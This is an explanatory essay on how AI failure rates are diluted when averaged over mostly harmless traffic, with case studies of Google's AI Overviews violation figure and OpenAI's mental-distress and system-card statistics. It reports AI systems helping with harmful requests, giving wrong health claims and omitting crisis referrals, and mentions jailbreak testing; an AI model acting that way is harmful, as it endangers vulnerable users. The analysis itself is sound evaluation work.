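# Averaging AI failure rates over mostly harmless traffic

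## How harmless traffic lowers a failure rate

An AI system's failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of queries. A query is one request to the system, such as a question typed into a chatbot. A failure is a reply that breaks a stated rule, such as one that gives working instructions for making a poison. Developers estimate failure rates before releasing a model and while people are using it, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release.

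A failure rate depends heavily on which queries are counted in the denominator. People mostly ask chatbots for help with email, homework, code and dinner, and a request for a lasagne recipe gives the system almost no opportunity to help someone do serious harm. If a developer divides its serious failures by every query it received, the result is usually tiny. Dividing the same failures by only the requests on which a failure could do real harm can give a rate thousands of times larger.

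OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two failure rates for harassment that differ by a factor of about 300. On difficult conversations built around cases that OpenAI's existing models handled badly, 17.8% of the model's replies broke OpenAI's rules. On conversations broadly representative of ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially violate the harassment policy, before any safeguards outside the model. OpenAI rightly cautions that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic. But 0.056% is an equally poor guide to how the model responds when someone tries to get abusive text from it.

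### The formula

Let N be the number of queries that a system receives in some period. Choose a subset of them on which failure matters most, such as requests made with harmful intent. This subset is the conditioning set, and four rates describe the situation:

- p, the all-traffic failure rate: failures divided by all queries.
- q, the harmful share: the fraction of all queries that belong to the conditioning set.
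- r, the conditional failure rate: failures within the conditioning set divided by the queries in it.
- b, the benign failure rate: failures outside the conditioning set divided by the queries outside it.

The conditioning set holds N·q queries, and a fraction r of them fail, which makes N·q·r failures. The remaining N·(1−q) queries add another N·(1−q)·b. Adding the two counts and dividing by N gives

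p = q·r + (1−q)·b

Other fields use the same calculation. Survey statisticians divide a population into subgroups, or strata, and Junker (2012) derives the general version in *Stratified Sampling Examples*, in which the population average is a weighted sum of the stratum averages and each weight is the stratum's share of the population. Epidemiologists use the same identity for death rates, and Miettinen calls it fundamental in *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates*. Here there are just two strata, with extremely unequal weights, so the overall failure rate p is very close to b, the rate on harmless traffic, and r, the rate on risky traffic, barely affects it. Dilution is the lowering of a reported failure rate by queries on which a serious failure could hardly occur.

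### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 million queries, and one in 10,000 comes from a person who wants help with something seriously harmful. The conditioning set then holds 10,000 queries. If the chatbot gives the help 20% of the time, it produces 2,000 serious failures. Assuming for now that no other query can produce such a failure (b = 0), p is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.002%, or one failure in 50,000 queries. Most people would consider a system with that failure rate careful, but few would if they knew that it helps one in five of the people who want to do serious harm.

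If the harmless traffic doubles, perhaps because the company has built the chatbot into an email program, the 10,000 harmful requests still arrive and 2,000 of them still succeed, but p halves to 0.001%. The model is no safer than before. If instead word spreads among criminals that the chatbot is useful and harmful requests double, p doubles although the model has not changed.

Assuming that b = 0 is reasonable for a narrow kind of failure, such as detailed help with a weapon, which hardly ever appears in reply to an innocent question. It is not reasonable if "failure" also includes milder things like a crude joke or a stray insult, which can appear in any reply. If b is 0.01%, or one harmless query in 10,000, the harmless traffic adds 9,999 failures and p rises to about 0.0120%. If the developer then cuts r from 20% to 2%, serious failures fall from 2,000 to 200, but p falls only to 0.0102%.

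| Situation | Failures on harmful queries | Failures on other queries | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 20%, b = 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.0020% |
| Same, harmless traffic doubled | 2,000 | 0 | 0.0010% |
| r = 20%, b = 0.01% | 2,000 | 9,999 | 0.0120% |
| r = 2%, b = 0.01% | 200 | 9,999 | 0.0102% |
| r = 40%, b = 0.008% | 4,000 | 7,999 | 0.0120% |

The last row is the worrying one because p is the same as in the third row, even though the model has become twice as likely to help with serious harm. A modest improvement in its everyday politeness exactly offset that increase.

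Sampling error also makes the change in the average hard to detect. To tell 0.0120% from 0.0102% with the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change), a developer would need to grade roughly five million random queries before the fix and five million after it. To tell an r of 20% from an r of 2%, it would need to grade only about fifty harmful queries each time.

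The size of b depends partly on what the developer counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an experiment that ran 90 prompts repeatedly on each model, for 9,000 replies per model, and scored the replies under three definitions of failure. The strict definition counted only harmful replies, the medium one added replies that failed to refuse, and the broad one also added gibberish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of replies, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%. The ratio between the models' failure rates therefore changed with the definition. An automated grader that wrongly flags innocent replies also inflates b, and when harmful queries are rare, these false flags can easily outnumber the real failures.

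### What a clean random sample can show

Suppose a developer does not know r and tries to learn about it by having graders read 200,000 random queries from the example's traffic. The graders find no serious failures. What can the developer conclude about r?

If n independent trials show no failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, the standard tool here, and Cook (2010) derives it in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n·ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a sample with no failures would occur less than one time in twenty.

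For 200,000 clean queries the bound on p is 0.0015%, which is strong evidence about p. But only about 20 of those queries were harmful, because q is 1 in 10,000. The rule also applies to subgroups, with n as the number of cases in the subgroup. Drug-safety specialists use it this way, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of side effects by age and gender. With n = 20 the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact figure of 13.9%. The approximation needs more cases, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restricts it to n above 30. So after 200,000 clean queries, the chatbot could still be helping with about one harmful request in seven.

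Even this is somewhat optimistic. The number of harmful queries in such a sample varies by chance and would usually fall between 12 and 29. With 12, the bound on r rises to 22%. The queries also may not be independent, since a person who wants something forbidden tends to ask several times, and 20 harmful queries might come from only five or six people.

The upper bound is the highest rate that the data do not rule out, but people often mistake it for an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for radiology. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%. The old agent's known risk was 0.15%. Based on these data alone, the new agent could be almost twelve times as dangerous as the old one, though hardly anyone would guess that it is. Winkler,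 Smith and Fryback therefore object to making decisions on the upper bound alone. They prefer to start with a prior, an explicit assumption about the rate before seeing the data, and to report the whole range of values that remain plausible afterwards.

Winkler and colleagues' method can be applied to the 20 harmful queries that produced no failures. A prior that treats every value of r as equally likely gives an average estimate of 4.5%, or about 455 failures over the 10,000 harmful queries in the example. The Jeffreys prior, also a common choice, puts more weight near 0% and 100% and gives 2.4%, or about 240 failures. The upper bound gives nearly 1,400. Because 20 queries provide little evidence, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, which is why Winkler and colleagues criticize supposedly neutral priors for samples that contain no events. A developer with results from earlier attacks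 on the model could use them to choose a better prior than either of these.

To bring the bound on r down to 1%, the developer needs about 300 harmful queries without a failure, which means reading about three million randomly sampled queries. The textbook remedy is to oversample, or draw more cases from the small group than its share of the population would justify. In Junker's example, a survey about sports facilities at Carnegie Mellon University, a proportional sample would include only a few student athletes, so a surveyor who cares about their opinion should pick more of them and reweight afterwards.

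*Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys* (2009) describes oversampling as relatively straightforward when the sampling list shows who belongs to the rare group, and as a major challenge when it does not. People with harmful intentions are the harder case because no list identifies them, whereas a university has a list of its athletes. Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, describe a two-phase method for the harder case. Researchers first use a cheap, imperfect screen to pick out probable members of the group from a large sample, then carry out the expensive examination mainly or only on those probable members. For a chatbot, an automated classifier would do the screening and a human reader would do the examination.

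Kalton and Anderson warn that when the group classified as non-members is huge, even a small proportion of mistakes in it can amount to a sizeable part of the rare group. In the running example, if just 0.005% of the nearly 100 million queries classified as harmless are in fact harmful, the screen has missed about 5,000 of the 10,000 harmful queries. The missed queries are probably not typical. A user who disguises a request well enough to get past the classifier has plausibly disguised it well enough to get past the model too, in which case the r that reviewers measure on the caught queries will be too low. Developers can avoid the search by writing harmful requests themselves, but then they have to argue that their requests resemble what real wrongdoers send.

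### Where the all-traffic rate is the right number

p is still a useful statistic. When b = 0, p = q·r, so N·p and N·q·r are the same count. For example, 100 million times 0.002% is 2,000, and so is 10,000 times 20%. Kalton and Anderson describe the same identity for health surveys, where the average cost of treating hearing defects over a whole population equals the share of people with hearing defects times their average cost. The total bill is the same whichever average one starts from. p is more convenient for planning around the total because it doesn't require deciding which queries are harmful. Developers who know N can multiply it by p to forecast incidents, and a ceiling on p then also caps the number of failures.

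Dilution does its damage when p travels without volume, mix or severity.

Volume is the simplest. A rate of one in a million sounds negligible until one learns that there are a million queries a day, at which point it means one harmful output a day on average, as a footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out. (The footnote also equates this average with the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day, which is really about 63%.)

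The mix of traffic matters when someone compares two systems, or one system at two dates. In *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* (1995), Curtin and Klein invent two communities of 10,000 people each. Community B has the higher death rate in every age group: 30, 50 and 70 per 1,000 from youngest to oldest, against 20, 40 and 60 in community A. Yet B's overall death rate is 40 per 1,000 and A's is 50, because 60% of A's residents are 65 or older and only 10% of B's are. A comparison of chatbots can reverse in the same way. Suppose a rival to the chatbot in the example helps with 40% of harmful requests but receives them only once in 40,000 queries. Its p is 0.001%, half the first chatbot's, even though it is twice as likely to help with a harmful request.

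Curtin and Klein apply both sets of age-specific rates to one common age mix, which gives 42 for A and 52 for B and so puts them in the right order. For chatbots, this would mean computing both rates with the same q. Curtin and Klein say that adjusted rates are good only for comparison, and that crude rates should be used for absolute magnitude. No single summary replaces the separate rates for each group.

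A failure count ignores severity because it weighs every failure equally. In the third row of the table above, 9,999 of the 11,999 failures might be bad jokes. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of failure solves most of this problem, and defining failure narrowly also drives b towards zero.

If the failure rate on harmless traffic (b) is zero, a reader can recover the failure rate on harmful traffic (r) by dividing the all-traffic failure rate (p) by the harmful share of traffic (q). For example, 0.002% divided by 0.01% is 20%. A developer could therefore make its all-traffic figure far more informative by also publishing the harmful share. This method stops working as b grows, because dividing by q multiplies every error by 10,000. If the developer's estimate of b is off by 0.001 percentage points, the implied r is off by ten percentage points.

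### Harmful intent and high stakes

So far the conditioning set has consisted of harmful-intent queries, which come from people who want to use the answer to do harm. A high-stakes query is one where a bad answer could do serious harm, whatever the user intends. Some queries are both, such as a request for nerve agent instructions from someone who plans to use the weapon. A person in a suicidal crisis intends no harm to others but may be harmed by a careless reply, so their query is high-stakes without harmful intent. A teenager who wants an insulting poem about a classmate has harmful intent of a sort, but the stakes are usually low.

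What counts as a failure also depends on the query. The system fails on a harmful-intent query by helping, but when a frightened parent asks about an overdose, it can fail by giving wrong advice or by refusing to give any. A model that refused everything would have an r of zero on harmful-intent queries and would be useless or dangerous to the parent. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 reflect some of this variety. They cover illicit requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and, separately, the quality of health answers, simulated conversations with distressed users, and coding agents that accidentally destroy a user's work.

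The choice between the two sets matters because any failure outside the conditioning set counts toward b. Suppose the example also includes 10,000 queries from people in crisis, and the chatbot answers 10% of them, or 1,000, badly. If the developer conditions only on harmful intent, those 1,000 failures are averaged over nearly 100 million other queries and add 0.001 percentage points to b, which nobody would notice. Crisis queries therefore need their own r.

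Intent is also harder to observe than stakes. A toxicologist and a poisoner can type the same sentence, and the log records only that sentence. A grader can usually judge from the text whether a wrong or overly helpful answer could hurt someone, but has to guess what the person wanted. An r for harmful-intent queries therefore depends on guesses about q, while an r for high-stakes queries mostly does not. However, including every toxicologist in the high-stakes set brings back some dilution.

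## Google's claim of one violation in 7 million queries

In May 2024 Google began showing everyone in the United States AI Overviews, which are short answers that a language model writes and Google places above the usual list of links. Within about two weeks, people were sharing screenshots of absurd ones. One recommended eating at least one rock a day, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

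Google responded in a blog post that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that seemed to show dangerous answers about depression and smoking in pregnancy, but admitted that others were real. It traced the rock advice to a satirical article that a geological software company had republished, and the glue advice to a discussion forum. It announced more than a dozen technical changes and said it had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that showed an overview.

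### What the figure counts

The numerator counts policy violations, which Google defines as overviews with information that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative". An answer can be completely wrong without meeting that definition. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a data analyst in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death, but a Daily Mail headline about it appeared just below the overview. Google's post said its tests found overviews about as accurate as featured snippets, the older boxes that show text from a web page, but it published no accuracy rate for either.

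The numerator also includes only the violations that Google found. Google wrote that it was monitoring feedback and external reports, but not how many overviews it had checked. If it caught one violation in ten, the true rate could be as high as one in 700,000. By the rule of three, Google would have to review a random sample of about 21 million overviews without finding a violation to show that the rate is below one in 7 million. Outsiders can hardly review that many. The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* noted at the time that neutral bodies would have to investigate before anyone could prove or disprove Google's claims.

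The denominator is unique queries, so a query counts once however many people type it. The Decoder reported the figure as a share of searches, which is a different quantity. Suppose people make 70 million searches using 7 million different queries, one of which produces a violation. The rate per unique query is one in 7 million. If only one person types the bad query, the rate per search is one in 70 million, but if 100,000 people type it, the rate is one in 700. Google said that the bad overviews were generally for uncommon queries. If that is also true of the policy violations, its figure overstates how often users saw one. But a single common health question with a harmful answer would make the figure an understatement.

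Google did not publish the number of unique queries, so any count of violations depends on an assumed volume, such as the three below.

| Assumed unique queries with an overview, per day | Violations found per day, fewer than | Violations found per year, fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1.4 | 520 |
| 100 million | 14 | 5,200 |
| 1 billion | 143 | 52,000 |

The yearly column treats each day's queries as new, although many of them recur.

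Even the number of searches that show an overview is uncertain. Common Sense Media's risk assessment *Google Search* puts Google's traffic at an estimated 14 billion queries a day. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a team at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026 and got an overview on 13.7% of them, according to the university's summary, WashU (2026). At that rate, about 1.9 billion searches a day would show an overview. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, got an overview on 67% of their American queries in 2025, which would give 9.4 billion. The difference comes largely from the samples. Two-thirds of Aral and colleagues' queries were questions, and in the Washington University searches nearly 65% of questions produced an overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Neither share describes May 2024,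 and both count searches rather than unique queries.

### When the mix of queries changes

Google gave no separate rate for health or any other high-stakes topic. It wrote that it had "strong guardrails" for news and health and had further refined when overviews appear for health questions. Google therefore decides which queries the rate covers, and can change them without announcing it.

Aral and colleagues measured one such change. They ran the same 11,372 real search queries in 2024 and 2025, so a change in what people ask cannot explain any difference between the years. The 2024 searches covered the seven countries that had AI Overviews at the time, and the 2025 searches covered 243 countries, for a total of 2.8 million search results. The share of Covid queries answered by AI rose from 1% in 2024 to over 66% in 2025. For other health queries, the share rose much less, from 51% in the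 seven countries to 58% worldwide.

The Covid result comes from only 74 queries, which Aral and colleagues repeated in many countries. If we treat those 74 as a random sample of Covid queries, the 2025 share could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 77%. The increase is much too large to be chance. Aral and colleagues link it to an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2025 and write that exposure jumped "almost overnight", but they ran their searches about ten months apart, so the results can't show when the change happened.

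An example with invented error rates shows how such a change affects an average. Suppose people type a million queries, 10,000 of them about Covid, and overviews appear on half of the other 990,000. Suppose also that 10% of Covid overviews are wrong, compared with 1% of the others.

| Situation | Covid overviews | Wrong Covid overviews | Other wrong overviews | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
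| AI answers 1% of Covid queries | 100 | 10 | 4,950 | 1.00% |
| AI answers 66% of Covid queries | 6,600 | 660 | 4,950 | 1.12% |
| Same, and other errors fall to 0.8% | 6,600 | 660 | 3,960 | 0.92% |

Wrong Covid answers increase 66-fold, but the average barely changes. If Google also improves its other answers slightly, the average falls, which looks like progress. The conditional failure rate for Covid doesn't show the increase either, since it is 10% in every row. The increase shows up only in the number of Covid overviews or the share of Covid queries that get one.

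Google can also lower the average by withholding overviews from queries that it expects to answer badly, which reduces real errors too. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this filtering in a test of 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care in April 2025. The code of the result pages contained 157 overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. About 16% of the hidden overviews had little relevance to the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Filtering is thus a real safety measure, but it also means that Google's figure covers only the queries that the filter let through. It doesn't count cases where a person needed an answer and got none as failures.

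### Independent tests of accuracy

Outside researchers can't sample Google's traffic, so they choose their own questions. At the request of the New York Times, the AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches with questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions that OpenAI built. The Star reports that the overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model. Oumi graded the answers with AI, which can make mistakes. Google replied that the test had "serious holes" because the benchmark contains errors and doesn't reflect what people actually search for.

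Google has a point about the questions, especially given the headlines that followed. TechSpot multiplied an error rate of about one in ten by 5 trillion searches a year and got more than 57 million wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search shows an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. If overviews appear on 13.7% of searches, as in the Washington University sample, the total is about 8 million an hour. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* used the same test to estimate 600 million wrong answers a day, less than half of what TechSpot's figure implies. Both outlets applied the error rate from a chosen set of questions to all traffic, which is the opposite mistake to dilution. Google could get a better number by grading a random sample of real overviews. It wrote in 2024 that it had tested the feature on samples of typical queries before launch, but its post gave no accuracy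 rate from those tests.

The Washington University team ran searches on trending topics and checked 98,020 claims in the resulting overviews against the pages the overviews cited. About 11% of the claims were unsupported, with 7% absent from the text the team could collect and 4% contradicting it. The team calls 11% an upper limit, partly because it could not fully capture forum posts and videos. An unsupported claim can still be true. In Oumi's February test, 56% of the correct answers linked to pages that did not completely support them.

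Health answers have received closer attention. In the pregnancy and baby care audit, 322 result pages showed both an overview and a featured snippet, and annotators judged the two inconsistent on about a third of them. Some of these were differences in emphasis or relevance, but on 20.5% of the 322 pages the two gave mismatched numbers or contradicted each other directly. If the two are equally accurate, as Google says, and at least one is wrong whenever they conflict in this way, each must be wrong on at least 10% of the 322 pages. The true figure may be lower because two different numbers can both be defensible, for instance when babies develop at different speeds, but matching the accuracy of featured snippets still isn't much reassurance.

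In January 2026 the Guardian published examples of misleading AI Overviews on health but no error rate. According to Search Engine Journal, Google responded that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of AI Overviews are "factual and helpful". *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*, in IBTimes UK, reports that Google later added that its clinicians had not found all the examples inaccurate. Google's "vast majority" claim covered all overviews, and it did not give a rate for health either.

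In the largest health test, from September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*) gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote grading criteria for each question. Overviews appeared on 96.4% of them. Another AI model, GPT-4.1, applied the physicians' criteria. In an earlier check, it had agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. Of the 861 overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that a good answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On those questions, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim.

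The 22.2% also covers only the overviews for which physicians expected and named specific errors. Over all 3,474 usable overviews, the rate would be about 13%, assuming the others contained no such error. The questions were also longer than ordinary searches, although Agnoli and colleagues reached the same main conclusions using only the shorter ones. The error rate also depends on how strictly the overviews are checked, since 28% of those that passed the general check contained an error that physicians had named.

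Common Sense Media tested Google between May and July 2026 from accounts it had registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. On questions with known answers, such as who holds an office, Google's overviews were accurate 85% to 90% of the time. On 214 prompts that called for a hotline or medical referral, such as explicit statements about suicide, the overviews provided one only 58% of the time. Common Sense Media does not average its scores because good results elsewhere would offset failures that can lead to a death. Google reviewed a draft and said it had made changes to address some of the prompts, but Common Sense Media had not verified those changes before publication.

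| Test | What counts as a failure | Sample | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, in The Star | Wrong answer to a factual question | 4,326 searches | 9% |
| WashU | Claim without support in the cited pages | 98,020 claims | up to 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health answer fails a general error check | 861 overviews | 6.6% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health answer contains an error that physicians named | 2,065 overviews | 22.2% |
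| Agnoli and colleagues | Emergency answer lacks a suitably urgent referral | 413 overviews | 5.1% |
| Common Sense Media | Crisis answer lacks a hotline or medical referral | 214 prompts | 42% |

The overviews handled HealthBench's emergencies better than SimpleQA's trivia, so health answers are not always worse than others, and a single rate for all health queries would also hide differences.

All of these rates are far higher than one in 7 million, and dilution cannot explain most of the gap. Suppose that 22.2% of health queries produced errors of the kind physicians identified, that Google counted each one as a violation, and that no other query produced a violation. The average would be below one in 7 million only if fewer than one query in 1.5 million were about health. In Aral and colleagues' sample, 7% of queries were. That sample isn't a copy of Google's traffic, but it can't overstate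 the share of health queries by a factor of 100,000. Most of the gap must therefore come from what Google counts as a violation and how many violations it finds. Even if all the violations Google found had been on health queries, and health was 7% of unique queries, the violation rate for health would still be below one in 490,000. Patients would learn little from a separate health rate unless Google also counted wrong answers.

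## OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT users in mental distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates, using more than one denominator, of how many people show signs of a mental health crisis while using ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports test results for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI retrained with help from more than 170 clinicians. The paper covers suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance, meaning attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

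| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These percentages describe how common such conversations are. The message shares correspond to q for high-stakes queries. Nothing in the table measures r.

### Counting users and counting messages

A person counts towards the share of users if a single conversation that week shows the signs. The share of messages divides the messages that show the signs by all messages, including the same person's questions about homework or dinner. If the average user sends m messages a week, and an affected user sends k messages that show the signs, then

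share of messages = share of users × k/m

For psychosis and mania, the share of messages is one-seventh of the share of users, so k is one-seventh of m. If the average user sent 25 messages a week (an invented figure), an affected user would send three or four that show signs of psychosis or mania. For emotional reliance, the number would be five.

The calculation doesn't work for suicide, because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users. It counted users whose conversations showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, but for messages it also counted implicit signs and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. The share of users would presumably exceed 0.15% under the broader definition.

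The share of users also depends on the length of the period. If the same people were in crisis all year, 0.15% a week would also be 0.15% a year, but if they were different people every week, it would be 7.8% a year. The share of messages doesn't grow like this as the period gets longer.

OpenAI's post gave only percentages, and journalists supplied the headcounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* and The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* both published that number for suicide and for emotional reliance, and 560,000 for psychosis or mania. The three numbers can't be added to get a total because some people appear in more than one group.

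NPR (2026) still used the figure "more than a million", based on the October 2025 data, in September 2026. By then ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), so an unchanged 0.15% would mean 1.5 million people. But the share may well have changed, and it was uncertain to begin with. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can greatly change such low numbers, partly because a detector for rare cases raises many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that alone would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The detector also misses people, which lowers the estimate.

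### Scores on difficult conversations

OpenAI tested the new GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. An automated grader judged whether the replies complied with OpenAI's written description of good behavior. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared over 1,800 replies from the new GPT-5 and GPT-4o, an older model. OpenAI also estimated how much failures had fallen in live traffic since the August version of GPT-5.

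| Area | Compliant, August GPT-5 | Compliant, October GPT-5 | Fall in failures on these tests | Fall in failures in live traffic | Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

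The fourth column follows from the two before it. For psychosis, for example, failures fell from 73% to 8%.

OpenAI measured the 9% failure rate on self-harm using conversations it picked because models were likely to fail on them. Its earlier tests had become too easy to show any progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says OpenAI built the sets around past failures, as it did with the difficult set for GPT-5.5, and also cautions that the results don't represent average traffic. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts in a short, clear message is probably easier to answer well than the people in these conversations.

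Building a test from past failures also exaggerates the new model's improvement. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of conversations with people in crisis, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, although they are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, so the effect on OpenAI's scores is surely smaller, but it could help explain why psychosis failures fell by 89% on the test and only 65% in live traffic.

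The scores were also unstable. The August model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in the October addendum and 68.8% in a table OpenAI published two weeks later, in November. For conversations that show an intent to self-harm, the October update raised the score from 87.4% to 93.3% in the addendum, but both versions scored 89.3% in the November table. OpenAI had said that the new evaluations might evolve, but a reader who relied on the November table would conclude that the update had made no difference in that category. The 92% applies only to the default model. In the November table, GPT-5 Thinking, a slower model that reasons before it replies, scored only 46.6% on the mental health set.

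The clinicians often disagreed. They reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, but two people who each approved 80% of replies at random would agree 68% of the time. Their disagreement implies a minimum for the absolute failure rate, which OpenAI left out. When two clinicians disagree about a reply, exactly one of them has called it undesirable. Pairs disagreed on 23% to 29% of replies, so at least 11.5% to 14.5% of all their ratings must be "undesirable". This minimum covers GPT-4o and GPT-5 together, on difficult conversations. If half the replies came from each model, the clinicians must have objected to at least 7.5% of GPT-5's replies in every area. For emotional reliance the minimum is about 8%, compared with a failure rate of 3% from the automated grader. The clinicians may have judged more strictly than the grader, or seen harder conversations.

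### From 9% to one in 22,000

Multiplying the 9% failure rate on difficult self-harm conversations by the 0.05% of messages that show suicidal signs gives 0.0045%, or about one message in 22,000. A company could publish that number as evidence that its product is extremely safe, and readers could not tell from it that the model failed in 9% of the difficult conversations.

The product is only an illustration of dilution. The 9% comes from conversations OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so it probably overstates r for typical messages about suicide. It also describes test conversations, while the 0.05% describes messages in real use. The product also omits failures on messages the detector missed, such as a veiled goodbye that the model didn't recognize either.

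OpenAI later published actual figures for all traffic. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9973% of the model's replies do not violate the self-harm policy, based on past conversations for which the new model wrote a new final reply. The other 0.0027%, about one in 37,000, violate the policy before any safeguards outside the model are applied. The card also reports scores from simulated conversations in which an artificial user tries to draw out bad replies over many turns.

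If b is zero, dividing this p from March 2026 by the q from October 2025 should give r.

| Area | Violations, all traffic (p) | Share of messages (q) | Implied r (p/q) | Violations in difficult simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0027% | 0.05% | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Psychosis, mania, delusions | 0.0027% | 0.01% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.0096% | 0.03% | 32% | 1.5% |

The implied rates are higher than those from simulations designed to be difficult, when they should be lower. The most likely cause is b, the rate at which the automated grader wrongly flags ordinary replies. Two wrong flags in every 100,000 ordinary replies would account for three-quarters of the psychosis figure. The categories also don't match exactly, because the mental health policy covers isolated delusions too, and people who use a reasoning model may talk about different things from ChatGPT users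 in general. In April 2026, OpenAI described this method as experimental and said its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The implied rates are therefore unusable, but OpenAI could resolve this by publishing p and q from the same conversations.

### The missing failure rate

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that failures in live traffic had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it did not give the failure rate before or after. A 65% fall could take the rate from 60% to 21%, or from 3% to about 1%. For every million messages that show suicidal signs, the first would leave 210,000 poor replies and the second about 10,000. OpenAI wrote that its models may not behave as intended "in some rare cases", which suggests something closer to the second.

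To calculate a relative fall, OpenAI must have estimated both rates. One defense of publishing only the ratio is that some errors cancel out. If the automated grader catches only half of all poor replies, both rates are half what they should be, but the ratio is still right. Random errors don't cancel, though, and the ratio has a larger relative error than either rate. The absolute rates would have been more informative, even with wide margins of error.

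OpenAI reported its May 2026 update in much the same way. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to the next, and training that helps the model notice when earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. On long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. If that means safe replies became 50% more frequent, they made up at most two-thirds of replies before the update, since their share can't exceed 100%. If it means unsafe replies halved, the share of safe replies before the update could have been anything.

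### When the tests and live traffic disagree

OpenAI has continued to test new models in both ways, and the results have not always agreed. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) explains the difference. The prepared tests are closer to a worst case and typically use very long conversations that already contain bad replies from past models. The live measurements come from A/B tests, in which some users receive the new model and others the old one. They reflect what people really ask, but they have wide margins of error because poor replies are rare.

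| New default model | Failures on prepared tests, previous model → new model | Live tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health: 5.6% → 11.7%; reliance: 1.4% → 5.5% | Mental health slightly better, reliance worse, both with low confidence |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm: 7.7% → 10.5% | No increase seen for self-harm |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Self-harm: 11.6% → 12.2%, not statistically significant | No increase seen for self-harm |

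In its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI promised to investigate the disparities between its prepared and live tests, and it repeated the promise two months later in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). One possible explanation is that the live tests are too small. At GPT-5.4's estimated rate, a million replies would contain about 27 violations of the self-harm policy, and chance alone would usually put the count anywhere from 17 to 38. A model that was a third worse could easily pass. A report of no increase is therefore weak evidence unless OpenAI also gives the size of the test.

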